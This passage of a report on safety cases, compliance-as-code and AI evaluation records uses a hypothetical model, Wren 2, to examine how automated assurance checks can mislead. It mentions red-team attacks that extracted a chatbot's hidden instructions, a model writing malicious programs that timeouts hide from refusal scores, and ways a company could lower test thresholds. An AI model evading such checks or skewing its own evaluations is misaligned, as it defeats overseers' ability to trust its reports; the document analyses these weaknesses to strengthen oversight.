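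Next, a program called Text2Test searched the requirements for contradictions and gaps, and generated tests from them. It found no contradictions, but reported that the low-battery requirements gave no command for a drone with working GPS and a battery level of 51. This was a false alarm, because that is normal flight, which a separate set of requirements covers, but someone who understood the drone had to recognise this. Text2Test also turned the requirements into a model for Sally, a program that tries to prove a stated property or find a counterexample. Another tool, Radler, built the software from a description of its parts and added checks that messages between them arrive on time.

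The team then loaded the results into RACK, a database that links each piece of evidence to the requirements it concerns and the tool that produced it. Other ARCOS teams used this evidence to build prototype assurance cases.

Some of DesCert's records show a gap between the proof and the property the engineers wanted to prove. They wanted to prove that the drone leaves normal flight whenever its battery falls below a threshold, but the query they gave Sally fixes the battery level at 19. Sally's proof therefore covers only that level, and someone still has to argue that the drone treats other low levels the same way.

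In a small demonstration project, a tool called Randoop generated 885 tests, and its evidence file records zero error-revealing tests. The same file shows that the engineers had configured Randoop not to output such tests, so the zero may reflect the setting. Someone could cite this file, which includes the code version and settings, to claim that testing revealed no errors, but it would be very weak evidence for that claim.

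By the end of the first phase, DesCert had shown that several tools could feed evidence about one drone module into a shared database. Only two of the code-analysis tools had finished plug-ins for running them as part of the build, and the team had not yet shown that the approach worked on larger systems. Shankar and colleagues hoped to compare costs once they had enough data.

Some of the technology has since reached users. Anyone can create an account on a public portal and run RACK, according to Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*. Lockheed Martin's ArcCert, introduced with DARPA's support, collects files from the development pipeline and builds assurance cases as the work proceeds. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* (Castillo-Effen and Traub, 2026) describes pilot projects on software that had to meet DO-178 or the US military's airworthiness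 handbook. Users said they needed less time and effort to prepare for certification, but the public summary of the talk gives no figures. None of these accounts reports whether the tools help evaluators do more thorough reviews, which was the problem DARPA started with.

### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case that was sound at certification can be wrong a year later because the system or its surroundings have changed. Castillo-Effen calls this "assurance rot". To remedy it, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the argument to measurements of the working system and revising it when those measurements change.

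In a later set of slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli gives two examples of update rules. If an argument assumes that traffic stays below a certain density and traffic exceeds it, software removes the parts of the argument that depend on that assumption. If confidence in a claim drops too far, software sends an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence for the claim.

Denney and Pai (2024) give a numerical example in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. An aircraft steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. If the network can't detect the centre line, a safeguard has to disengage it. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, an estimated reliability of 75 per cent. The safety case then allows the safeguard at most two failures in ten taxi runs under the same conditions.

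To get aircraft off the runway faster, the operators let them drift further before the safeguard steps in. Four runs out of ten now fail the original requirement, which is more than the limit allows. Denney and Pai combine the old and new results to get a success rate of (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or about 71 per cent. They also raise their estimate of how often something hides the runway markings. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. That is still in the "low" risk category, and they conclude that the change may be acceptable.

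The operators then delay the emergency braking as well, and the estimate rises to 24 in 100,000. This exceeds the target even though no aircraft has left the runway. The figures are invented, but they show that a broken limit is only a reason to recalculate the risk. The operators need the new estimate to decide whether to carry on.

An AI developer shouldn't combine results across checkpoints in this way, because the old results would bias the estimate towards the previous model's behaviour.

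Dynamic safety cases still seem to be rare in practice. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) examine the idea using robots that work alongside people, and write that practical applications "remain scarce". There has been at least one commercial attempt, a product for companies that develop self-driving vehicles, which Cârlan (2023) presented in *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop*.

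Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have written sketches and templates for them. Feakins and colleagues criticise such work for focusing on the decision to deploy. A developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft maker can also point to design decisions that made an accident less likely. Feakins and colleagues also object to one template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

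### A checkpoint that breaks the case

Suppose Halden writes a safety case while still training Wren 2. The main claim is that Wren 2 can't give a novice serious help in attacking the control system of a waterworks. This claim rests on two smaller ones.

One claim in the safety argument is that Wren 2 can't do most of the technical work by itself. The pipeline gives every checkpoint the same 50 tasks, and Halden has set a limit of 15 solved tasks. The current checkpoint solves 11.

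The other is that Wren 2 adds little to what a novice could find elsewhere. Six control-system engineers spent a week trying to get a usable plan out of an earlier checkpoint and judged its help no better than published manuals. Arranging such a study takes a month, so Halden can't repeat it for every checkpoint. Its written rule is that the study remains valid as long as the test score stays within the limit.

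Both smaller claims depend on the assumption that users can only chat with Wren 2, which has no tools for running programs or scanning networks.

Then a new checkpoint solves 19 tasks.

| Part of the case | Status | What software can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren 2 can't do most of the technical work | The new score contradicts it | Compare 19 with the limit of 15 and mark the claim red | Whether the newly solved tasks would matter in a real attack |
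| Wren 2 adds little to other sources | Stale, because the rule for reusing the study no longer applies | Mark the claim orange and notify the safety team | Whether to repeat the study |
| Users can only chat with Wren 2 | No change that Halden knows of | Check that the product's own tools are switched off | Whether customers connect tools of their own |
| Wren 2 can't give a novice serious help | Stale, because it needs both smaller claims | Follow the links upward and block the release | Whether to retrain, add safeguards or change the argument |

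The main claim may still be true, but Halden no longer has good grounds for making it. The claim that Wren 2 refuses 98 per cent of malware requests doesn't depend on this score, so the software leaves it unchanged, though the new checkpoint still needs its own refusal test.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) marks claims green for high confidence, orange for uncertainty and red for little or no confidence. It gives two rules for what happens to a higher-level claim when one of the claims supporting it is red. Under the strict rule the higher-level claim always turns red, while under the permissive rule it turns red only if none of its other supporting claims is green.

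Halden's argument depends on both smaller claims, so Halden should use the strict rule. If it had chosen the permissive rule and forgotten to link the expert study to a checkpoint, the study would have stayed green and the main claim wouldn't have turned red. Software can apply either rule, but someone who understands the argument has to choose which one.

The safety team first examines the newly solved tasks. If they only involve looking things up in equipment manuals, the team may decide that the limit was too crude and raise it. Raising the limit is also the easiest way to resume the release, so the team should write down its reasons and get someone outside the project to agree.

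If the new checkpoint can write working attack code, the team can repeat the expert study, but it may have to give up the claim that Wren 2 can't help. Halden could argue instead that its safeguards stop Wren 2 from helping. People would have to write that new argument, using refusal tests and attempts to get past the filters as evidence.

The assumption about tools needs attention too. Wren 2's own tools are still switched off, so the software leaves the assumption green. But Halden also sells access to business customers, who can connect Wren 2 to their own programs, and Halden's settings don't show whether they have.

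### Keeping a bad argument up to date

Automatic updating can make a flawed argument more persuasive because it looks current. Suppose some customers had connected their own tools months before the new checkpoint. The assumption would already have been false, but every earlier checkpoint had scored within the limit, so the pipeline had put a new date beside the main claim each time. A reader would have seen a safety case that was a few hours old, and might have trusted it more than an old report with the same mistake.

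Denney and Pai want every measurable part of a safety argument to have a corresponding measurement, but their framework also allows other reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the measurements might all stay the same.

Updating a safety case also does little to reduce its writers' bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) discusses two criticisms from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. The first is that companies often leave the safety case until development is over, which continuous evidence can fix. The second is that people who write safety cases presume the system is safe enough and then look for evidence to support this, which they can do as easily during development as at the end.

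Supporters can reply that explicit links make a flaw easier to find. Shankar and colleagues, who discuss the safety case for a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in 2006, judge an assurance case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can go through it step by step and find its flaws. Halden's case does fairly well by that standard, because the assumption about tools has its own line, with links to both smaller claims. A reviewer who knows how business customers use Wren 2 could see within minutes that the assumption is false and that the whole case depends on it. In a 300-page report, the same assumption might be half a sentence in the description of a test.

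This is a good reply when somebody has written the assumption down. If nobody at Halden had thought about tools, there would be no line for the reviewer to question. The reply also depends on someone looking for flaws, and a screen full of green rows gives people little reason to look. There isn't much evidence on how often they do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) observe in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified safety cases with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments, and the argument for explicit links is largely of the same kind.

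Halden could reduce the danger by recording objections in the case itself. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a method in which engineers express their belief in each claim in words, such as "very high", and software combines these judgements, taking account of objections and current measurements. Halden could also show two dates beside each claim, one for the latest measurement and one for the last time a person tried to prove the argument wrong. For example, the main claim about Wren 2 might show a test from this morning and a review from last spring.

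## Compliance rules run as checks in the development pipeline

Halden set its own limit of 15 solved tasks, and its pipeline compares every checkpoint with that limit. A pipeline can apply a customer's or a government's rules in the same way. In this practice, called compliance-as-code, engineers write each rule as a test, and the pipeline runs the tests and stores the results as evidence. Cloud security is a natural place to start because many of its rules concern settings that a computer can read.

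### From a paragraph to a program

Suppose Halden wants to sell Wren 2 to US government agencies. Its cloud service must first pass a security review under FedRAMP, the federal programme that has vetted such services since 2011. One requirement is that Halden limit the traffic that can enter and leave its servers. Under FedRAMP's older procedure, known as Rev5, Halden would describe its firewalls in a written security plan, and an outside assessor would check the plan against the servers once a year. These plans often exceed 800 pages, according to *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), an account by an engineer who led several submissions under FedRAMP's newer procedure.

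A short program can check the same requirement. It gets a list of Halden's servers from the cloud provider, reads each server's traffic settings and fails if any server accepts connections that Halden hasn't approved. It saves the settings, the time and the result. If an engineer opens a port on one of 200 servers to fix a fault and forgets to close it, the check fails on its next run, whereas the written plan could stay wrong until the next audit. But the check only covers servers on the list, so it will pass without examining a server that someone set up under an account everyone has forgotten.

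NIST, the US standards agency, developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a common format for rules and results like these, so that one company's software can read another's files. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe OSCAL's six kinds of file, shown here with examples from Halden.

| OSCAL file | Contents | Halden's example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of rules | Limit traffic to and from every server |
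| Profile | The rules that apply in one setting | Rules for a service that handles government data |
| Component definition | How a product meets particular rules | The firewall closes every port except those listed |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria | Read every server's settings each hour |
| Assessment results | Outcomes, with values and times | 199 of 200 servers passed at 14:00 |
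| Plan of action and milestones | How the company will fix failures | Close the open port by Friday |

Halden can keep these files beside its code and see who changed a rule and when. A validator can confirm that a results file has the right layout, but it would accept a file reporting 200 passes from a check that never ran.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues want to use OSCAL for AI rules, partly because FedRAMP has adopted it. They write that FedRAMP requires it for every authorisation, but that doesn't match its current rules. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, companies on the Rev5 route are moving from Word and Excel templates to simplified JSON files, with OSCAL as an option in some cases. FedRAMP has also abolished the plan of action and milestones, because companies mostly used it to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods.

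### What FedRAMP 20x has produced

FedRAMP launched its newer procedure, 20x, in March 2025. At the start of that fiscal year, final authorisations under the older procedure were taking more than a year, nearly 90 services were waiting, and only about 350 had been authorised in 13 years, according to FedRAMP's annual review (2025).

Under 20x, a company must show that its service has a set of security capabilities called Key Security Indicators. The first pilot had seven indicators, divided into 51 validations. One validation is the rule about limiting traffic, which a program can check easily. Another requires the company to design its systems to "minimize the attack surface", and no setting can show that a design does this. FedRAMP wanted automated validation for more than 80 per cent of requirements, but accepted that some checks would stay manual for the time being. Neither Teuscher nor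 FedRAMP's summaries of the pilots report what share the pilot companies achieved.

The numbers below come from FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP's similar summary of the second pilot (2026), and Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot | April to September 2025 | 26 complete submissions, 13 reviews finished |
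| Second pilot | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 qualifying submissions, with the first authorisations on 6 March and six more by 27 April |
| Open to all providers | From August 2026 | Seven Class A certifications and one Class C by 3 November, with nearly 100 products in process |

The classes run from A, the entry level, to D, for the most demanding uses. The AI search company Perplexity earned the first full Class C certification. The Class A total is weak evidence that companies use automated checks, because a company can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report (FedRAMP, 2026), a conventional auditor's report on how well its controls worked over a period of months. Still, 20x is now more than an experiment, as FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

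FedRAMP's most impressive figure for speed comes from Rev5, its older route. FedRAMP cut the final review of Rev5 applications from more than a year to under 30 days, mainly by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and narrowing the scope of that review. It also granted 131 authorisations through Rev5 that fiscal year, compared with 13 through 20x.

FedRAMP wants to authorise qualified services within 30 days of submission. Its pilot summaries give no average time for 20x, but the dates show that half the submissions in the first pilot took longer than 30 days. The last packages arrived by 18 August, and 13 of the 26 still had no finished review at the end of September, at least six weeks later. Companies were producing automated evidence faster than FedRAMP's staff could review it, which FedRAMP attributes to unexpected demand. A government shutdown then delayed the reviews further.

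Outside assessors still take part. In the first pilot, as FedRAMP (2025) described it that August, each company automated its checks and then had an assessor validate its approach. FedRAMP concluded from this pilot that assessment "would need to change entirely" from the usual control-by-control audit. In the second pilot, reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the checks, and when the company had explained what each piece of evidence was for and what would count as a failure.

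An assessor who used to read a paragraph about a firewall may therefore have to read the program that tests it, which takes a different skill. Assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply they should test, and FedRAMP acknowledged afterwards that they needed more guidance. In aviation, DO-330's qualification levels specify how deeply to test.

Ordinary companies will probably find 20x harder than the pilot companies did. The largest group of submissions to the first pilot came from vendors of compliance software, who already had the skills and a commercial reason to succeed. Teuscher's team needed only one or two full-time engineers, but it used AI tools and could build on earlier audits. Even among these volunteers, FedRAMP found some submissions excellent and others "terribly confusing".

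FedRAMP believes that the new approach improves security, but the two pilot summaries don't compare the weaknesses that each procedure found. A 20x validation package reflects only what the checks examine, so the forgotten server would still be missing from it. FedRAMP therefore claims too much when it says, in describing its marketplace labels, that the package "always accurately reflects the service's current status".

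A 20x certification also covers only a service's security. If Halden earned one, agencies would learn more about how well it protects their data, but not about whether Wren 2 helps people write malware.

### Five checks on a credit-scoring model

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties to OSCAL so that it can describe checks on an AI model. They test it on credit scoring, using a public German data set of 1,000 loan applicants classed as good or bad credit risks. The lead author's company makes the tool, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

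A compliance officer first writes a policy file. The entry for gender specifies a "disparate impact" calculation, which divides one group's rate of an outcome by the other's. It sets a minimum of 0.80 and cites the four-fifths rule, which US employment regulators adopted in 1978, as the reason. It also states that the check runs during training and that a failure should stop the pipeline. Finally, it links the check to a risk and a remedy in the company's risk register. These links make the fairness rule traceable, as the trace table did for the landing-gear horn.

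The developer then adds two commands around the training script, one to start recording and one to apply the policy. Seven probes collect evidence while the script runs:

- The code probe traces which library functions the script calls.
- The integrity probe hashes the data and the finished weights.
- The software probe lists every package, including 12 dependencies in this run.
- The environment probe identifies the operating system and similar details.
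- The hardware probe measures the computer's workload, here four processors and 2.1 gigabytes of memory.
- The carbon probe estimates emissions, here 0.002 kilograms of carbon dioxide.
- The enforcement probe covers the policy checks themselves.

Most of this helps a reader work out what ran. The five controls in the policy file test whether the data and the model are acceptable.

| Control | When it runs | Result | Limit | Outcome |
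|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the smaller class relative to the larger | Before training | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Gender ratio | Before training | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Age ratio | Before training | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | After training | 0.795 | Minimum of 0.70 | Pass |
| Difference between men and women in the model's predictions | After training | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

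The age result means that one age group had the outcome only two-sevenths as often as the other. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't explain why the limit is 0.50 for age but 0.80 for gender, although their format has a field for such explanations.

Whoever writes the policy decides in advance whether the tool records a failure silently, sends a warning or halts the pipeline. In the demonstration, training went ahead, and the open item on age was put in a plan of action and milestones. FedRAMP has just abolished this type of document because companies used it to put off repairs.

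To correct for gender, the team weighted applicants so that some influenced the training more than others. Each applicant's weight is the share of people who would have that gender and credit class if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have them. In this data set, 31 per cent of applicants are women and 30 per cent are bad risks, so 9.3 per cent would be women classed as bad risks if gender and credit class were unrelated. The actual share is 10.9 per cent, so each of these women gets a weight of 9.3/10.9, or about 0.85, while each woman classed as a good risk gets about 1.08. After this correction, the model's predictions for men and women differed by only 0.012.

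The limits on the finished model are easy to meet. Since 70 per cent of the applicants are good risks, a program that approved everyone would have an accuracy of 0.70 on the full data set, which is exactly the limit. It would also get a perfect score on gender, because it would treat men and women identically, but it would be useless to a bank. The real model's accuracy is better, at 0.795, but a reader who saw only the word "pass" would have little way to tell.

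### A pass that depends on the coding

The published gender ratio of 0.818 doesn't match the group rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues call these the "positive rates" but don't say which outcome is positive.

The ratio of 0.429 between the two classes in the first control means that one has 300 applicants and the other has 700. Both positive rates are close to 30 per cent, so "positive" must refer to the smaller class, which in this data set is the bad risks. The calculation changes if good risks count as positive.

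| Outcome coded as positive | Women | Men | Lower rate divided by higher | Against 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit risk | 35.16% | 27.68% | 0.787 | Fail |
| Good credit risk | 64.84% | 72.32% | 0.897 | Pass |

These are the same people, and the gap between men and women is 7.48 percentage points in both rows. The ratio changes because 7.48 points is a larger part of 35 than of 72.

The four-fifths rule compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome, such as a job. For a loan, the favourable outcome should be coded as "good credit risk", and the data would then pass with a ratio of 0.897. But neither this coding nor the opposite one produces the published 0.818. A reader of the policy file can't work out which calculation the check performs, because none of the 16 new properties records which outcome is favourable. Adding a field for the favourable outcome would fix this.

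The choice matters even more for rare outcomes. Suppose Wren 2 wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless questions in English and 4 per cent in Spanish. If Halden compares answer rates, the ratio is 96/99, or 0.97, and the check passes easily. If Halden compares refusal rates, the ratio is 1/4, or 0.25. A Spanish speaker is four times as likely to be wrongly refused, but even an accurate record of the first check would not show this.

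### Forty-three checks on a chatbot

Credit scoring suits this method because the model gives one of two answers. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies the method instead to two business systems that generate text. It turns the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. Some are checked before deployment, some determine whether a deployment can go ahead, and the rest are checked while people use the system.

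The main test case was a chatbot for a regulated advisory business. It answers 12,000 questions a day by searching 84,000 documents and passing what it finds to a language model. The company already audited the chatbot by hand every quarter.

One of the simplest and most useful criteria hashes the document collection as well as the model's weights, and requires a new assessment if the documents differ from those that people last assessed. Staff rebuilt the collection every week, and over six weeks the share of fabricated answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The weights had not changed, so a pipeline that fingerprinted only the weights would have reported no change, whereas this criterion detected the first rebuild.

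A manual audit had confirmed eight problems with the chatbot, and the framework found all eight. Most were steps that the company had skipped. For example, nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks or for bias, the logs didn't include a setting that controls how random its answers are, and a third of the 42,000 fine-tuning examples had no recorded source. A program with a checklist finds omissions like these easily, so matching the audit is less impressive than it would have been if the auditors had found subtler hazards.

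The manual audit took 72 hours and the framework took 18, which Paul and Nandy describe as a saving of roughly 75 per cent. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the framework had flagged. Paul and Nandy don't break down the 72 hours this way, so readers can't tell whether reviewing became quicker or only evidence collection did.

Paul and Nandy also don't report how long it took to write the 43 criteria and connect them to the chatbot. The framework saves 54 hours per audit, so if the preparation took 540 hours, a company with quarterly audits would need two and a half years to recover that time. They don't count false alarms either, so the reviewers may have spent most of their 14 hours on the eight real problems, or they may have dismissed dozens of others. The paper also doesn't state whether the people who ran the framework already knew what the auditors had found.

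The second system writes marketing copy. The framework again matched the manual audit, this time on four problems, but the paper doesn't report how many hours this took.

### How a modest claim lowers the bar

The AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number, and a pipeline needs one. Paul and Nandy calculate it like this:

limit = max(floor, claimed baseline − tolerated drop)

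The floor is a minimum for the whole field, perhaps from a published benchmark. The claimed baseline is the robustness that the company states in its technical documentation, and the tolerated drop is how far below that baseline the company will let the system fall. The limit is either the floor or the baseline minus the drop, whichever is higher.

Suppose a chatbot resists 91 per cent of the attacks in a test. The check requires at least 85 per cent and allows a result up to 3 points below the maker's claim, so the chatbot passes if its maker claimed 94 per cent or less.

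| Claimed baseline | Baseline minus drop | Limit | Result for a score of 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 93% | 93% | Fail |
| 90% | 87% | 87% | Pass |
| 86% | 83% | 85% | Pass |

A company can therefore make the test easier by promising less. It might still want to advertise a high figure, but an engineer who has to get a release through the pipeline would prefer a low one.

Paul and Nandy answer that the pipeline stores all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can challenge them. This is much better than burying a number in a script. But an assessor who suspects that 90 per cent is too low needs something to compare it with. Starting from the best score the system has achieved would be safer, because the company can't lower that score by rewording a document, and the floor would matter less.

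Paul and Nandy don't give the three inputs for their own chatbot. Of the 200 attacks they tried, 23 per cent extracted its hidden instructions and 8 per cent obtained advice it was supposed to withhold. They report that both results broke the limit, but since nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks before, it isn't clear what baseline its documentation could have included.

The bias check has a similar weakness, because a company could improve its chatbot's chances of passing by testing it on fewer questions. The check sends the chatbot the same questions on behalf of different kinds of user and measures eight features of the answers, such as how cautious they are and how often they include a disclaimer. The chatbot passes if none of the features differs between groups by more than chance could explain. Suppose it adds a disclaimer to 20 per cent of answers for younger people and 30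 per cent for older people. With 50 questions for each group, that gap could easily be due to chance, so the chatbot passes. With 500 for each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the chatbot fails. Paul and Nandy used 500 questions in total and found differences in three features, but they don't set a minimum number of questions.

### Are fifty answers a day enough?

The chatbot's operators were reviewing 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4 per cent. One criterion calculates how many they would need to review to detect a 5 per cent fall in quality with 95 per cent confidence. Paul and Nandy report that 0.4 per cent was far too low, but they don't give the required number.

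On one reading, 50 answers are nearly enough. If 5 per cent of answers are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all fine is 0.95ⁿ. For 50 answers this is about 0.08, so the reviewers have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. They would need 59 answers for a 95 per cent chance. If the fault lasted a second day, they would have seen 100 answers, and the chance would be over 99 per cent.

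But the reviewers can't tell from one bad answer how common the problem is or whether it's getting worse. The number they need depends on what "detect" means.

| Meaning of "detect" | Answers to review |
|---|---|
| A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5 per cent are bad | 59 |
| An 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm | About 150 |
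| An estimate of the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence | About 385 |

Fifty is far fewer than 385, so the verdict may be right on that reading, but the word "detect" alone isn't enough to establish that. The percentage of answers reviewed is also a poor guide. If the chatbot handled 120,000 questions a day, reviewing 59 answers would still give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a bad one, even though that is only 0.05 per cent of the total.

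All these figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad answer. If reviewers miss half of the bad answers, they need to check 119 answers instead of 59.

The criterion exists because the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and intervene. Paul and Nandy's framework has three forms of oversight: a person approves an action before it happens, a person reviews it soon afterwards, or people check a sample. Reviewing answers the next day is too late for a customer who has already followed bad advice. The company first has to decide which questions are serious enough for a person to see the answer before the customer does, and that decision may matter more than the sample size.

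### A later deadline and unfinished standards

Both papers give August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed them. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

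The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the standards that will spell out how to comply. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Until then, developers who turn the Act into tests are testing against their own interpretation of it. Paul and Nandy accept this, and point out that changing a stored limit later is easy. A company can also regrade old results under the final standard if it stored every answer and score. If it stored only "pass", it has to repeat the tests, possibly on a model it no longer runs.

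The standards also have to specify when a changed system needs a new assessment. Under the Act, a company has to repeat its formal conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". The chatbot's weekly rebuilds more than doubled its rate of fabricated answers, but Paul and Nandy argue that changes of this kind don't clearly count as substantial modifications.

In 2026 the European standards organisation ETSI published a technical specification, ETSI TS 104 008. It sets out a framework for conformity assessment based on continuous auditing, so that the assessment stays up to date as the system changes between formal reviews. Paul and Nandy point out that the specification isn't one of the harmonised standards under the Act, so following it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity. They add that it doesn't define which changes to a language model should trigger a new assessment,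 so companies have to decide that themselves.

Paul and Nandy propose responses graded by the severity of the change. The mildest changes trigger automatic robustness tests within four hours. More serious ones also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours. If monthly tests show that the system has gained a new ability, the company repeats the whole assessment. Paul and Nandy chose the time limits themselves, but a company that adopted something similar would at least have decided how to respond before a release depended on that decision.

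### Duties that resist encoding

Before any of these checks can run, someone has to decide whether the AI Act treats the system as high-risk. Paul and Nandy leave this decision out of their framework because it is a legal judgement, and it can be difficult. Their chatbot counts as high-risk under a provision on assessing people's creditworthiness, but a company could argue at length about whether giving general financial advice falls under that provision.

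Cilla Ugarte and colleagues show how easily the classification can go wrong. Their second test system finds anatomical structures in CT scans, and they place it under point 5(a) of the Act's Annex III, which covers decisions about access to public benefits and services. AI in medical devices generally becomes high-risk through the EU's product safety laws in Annex I instead, and now has the later deadline. The tool still ran the scan checks and produced 37 rows of results in a valid format, because the format doesn't depend on the legal category being right. This mistake would only make a company prepare eight months early, but a company that wrongly decided its system wasn't high-risk at all might never switch on the checks.

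Organisational duties are hard to encode for a different reason. A program could handle small parts of them, such as confirming that a registration number exists or that someone reviewed the quality manual within the past year, but it couldn't check whether employees follow the manual when a launch is running late. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues exclude Articles 16 and 17 of the Act, which cover a provider's general responsibilities and its quality management system. Paul and Nandy also exclude quality management, along with the formal assessment procedure and registration with the authorities.

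Automated checks can only partly cover responsibilities shared between companies. A business that builds on another company's model depends on that company for information about the model's training. Paul and Nandy's pipeline checks that the required summary of the training data exists and is machine-readable. The law and the contract between the companies determine whether the summary is detailed enough and which company has to act if it is wrong.

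Searching for risks may be the hardest duty to encode. The chatbot's risk register listed 14 risks, but none concerned the ability it had gained from further training to reason through regulations in several steps. The framework flagged the omission, as the auditors had. But a person still had to work out what could go wrong when a chatbot reasons confidently about regulations it only partly understands, and whether the business should offer that advice.

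## Evaluation records tied to the exact model tested

A regulator who doubts an automated pass has to examine the test run that produced it. Suppose a government tester questions Halden's claim that Wren 2 refuses at least 98 per cent of malware requests. If Halden has kept the model's answers, the tester can grade them again. To repeat the run, the tester also needs the same model, prompts and settings.

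### What the record has to hold

Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log file for every run. The table compares what an outsider needs with the fields listed in *inspect_ai.log*, UK AISI's reference guide to these files.

| What an outsider needs | Why it matters | What an Inspect log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model | Identifies the weights that gave the answers | The model's name, with no field for a hash |
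| System prompt | Standing instructions change how often a model refuses | The prompt Inspect sent, but not one added by the model's server |
| Tools | A model that can run programs can do more harm | Tool calls and the type of test environment |
| Safeguards | A filter may have stopped an answer the model was willing to give | No separate field |
| Sampling settings | They control how random the answers are | The settings, including any changes during the run |
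| Task version | Someone may have edited the prompts or the code | Version number, code revision and software packages, with a warning if the code had unsaved changes |
| Full transcripts | Allow a new grader to check the old one | Every prompt, message, answer and score |
| Grader | A different grader can give a different score | The scoring program and its settings |
| Failures and excluded runs | Leaving them out can flatter the model | Errors, retries and any answers that someone later ruled invalid |

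The missing hash is the most serious gap. If Halden's engineers load new weights on Tuesday under the name "wren-2-candidate", Monday's and Wednesday's logs will show the same model name even though the weights differ. Halden can fix this by having its pipeline write the hash into the log's free-form notes. It should record the safeguards there too.

Errors can distort a score as much as a change of model can. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 malware prompts run out of time, and Halden grades only the other 980. If Wren 2 refuses 966 of those, its reported refusal rate is 98.6 per cent. But if the 20 ran out of time because Wren 2 was writing long malicious programs, the true rate is 96.6 per cent. An Inspect log records any limit that stopped an answer, so a reader can find those 20 and see what Wren 2 had written.

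According to UK AISI's *Log Files* user guide, Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes, and a retry creates a new file without overwriting the old one. If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the file keeps the original score along with the editor's name and reason. A reader can export a run's settings and use them to start a new run.

None of this stops a dishonest team, because anyone with access to the folder can edit a log or delete the log of a run that went badly. Halden could guard against this by numbering its runs and sending each log's hash to someone outside the team as soon as the run ends. An altered log would no longer match its hash, and a deleted one would leave a gap in the numbers.

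### Two reporting standards

Most outsiders will see a report, not Halden's logs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what such a report should contain. The criteria cover tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though most would suit tests for other dangers too. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

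Under STREAM, a developer has to report several things that an Inspect log doesn't contain. It has to state whether it tested the version it released and which safeguards were on. It also has to explain how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, what score would have counted as a sign of danger, and whether it chose that score before running the test. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can give them to an independent body, which then confirms this in the report.

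STREAM is less strict about the model's identity. Its example of excellent reporting identifies two versions of a fictional model by name and a timestamp accurate to the second. Adding a hash would let an outsider match each version to a file, which a timestamp doesn't allow.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem that every organisation stores its results differently. It introduces a shared file format, programs that convert Inspect logs and other common types into it, and a public database. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results from 31 formats.

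The database shows how much information is lost between a test and its publication. Batzner and colleagues found that the model's name was always present across the 31 formats, but the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was present only 23 per cent of the time on average, and the platform that ran the model 27 per cent. Such details can change a result substantially. Different sources reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the open model LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge exam because they used different evaluation software.

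Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing, which is the only way to collect so many old results. STREAM would deduct points for many of the same omissions. A developer can use both standards only if it logged details such as the sampling temperature when it ran the evaluation, because neither standard can recover them later.

### From a hash to a signed statement

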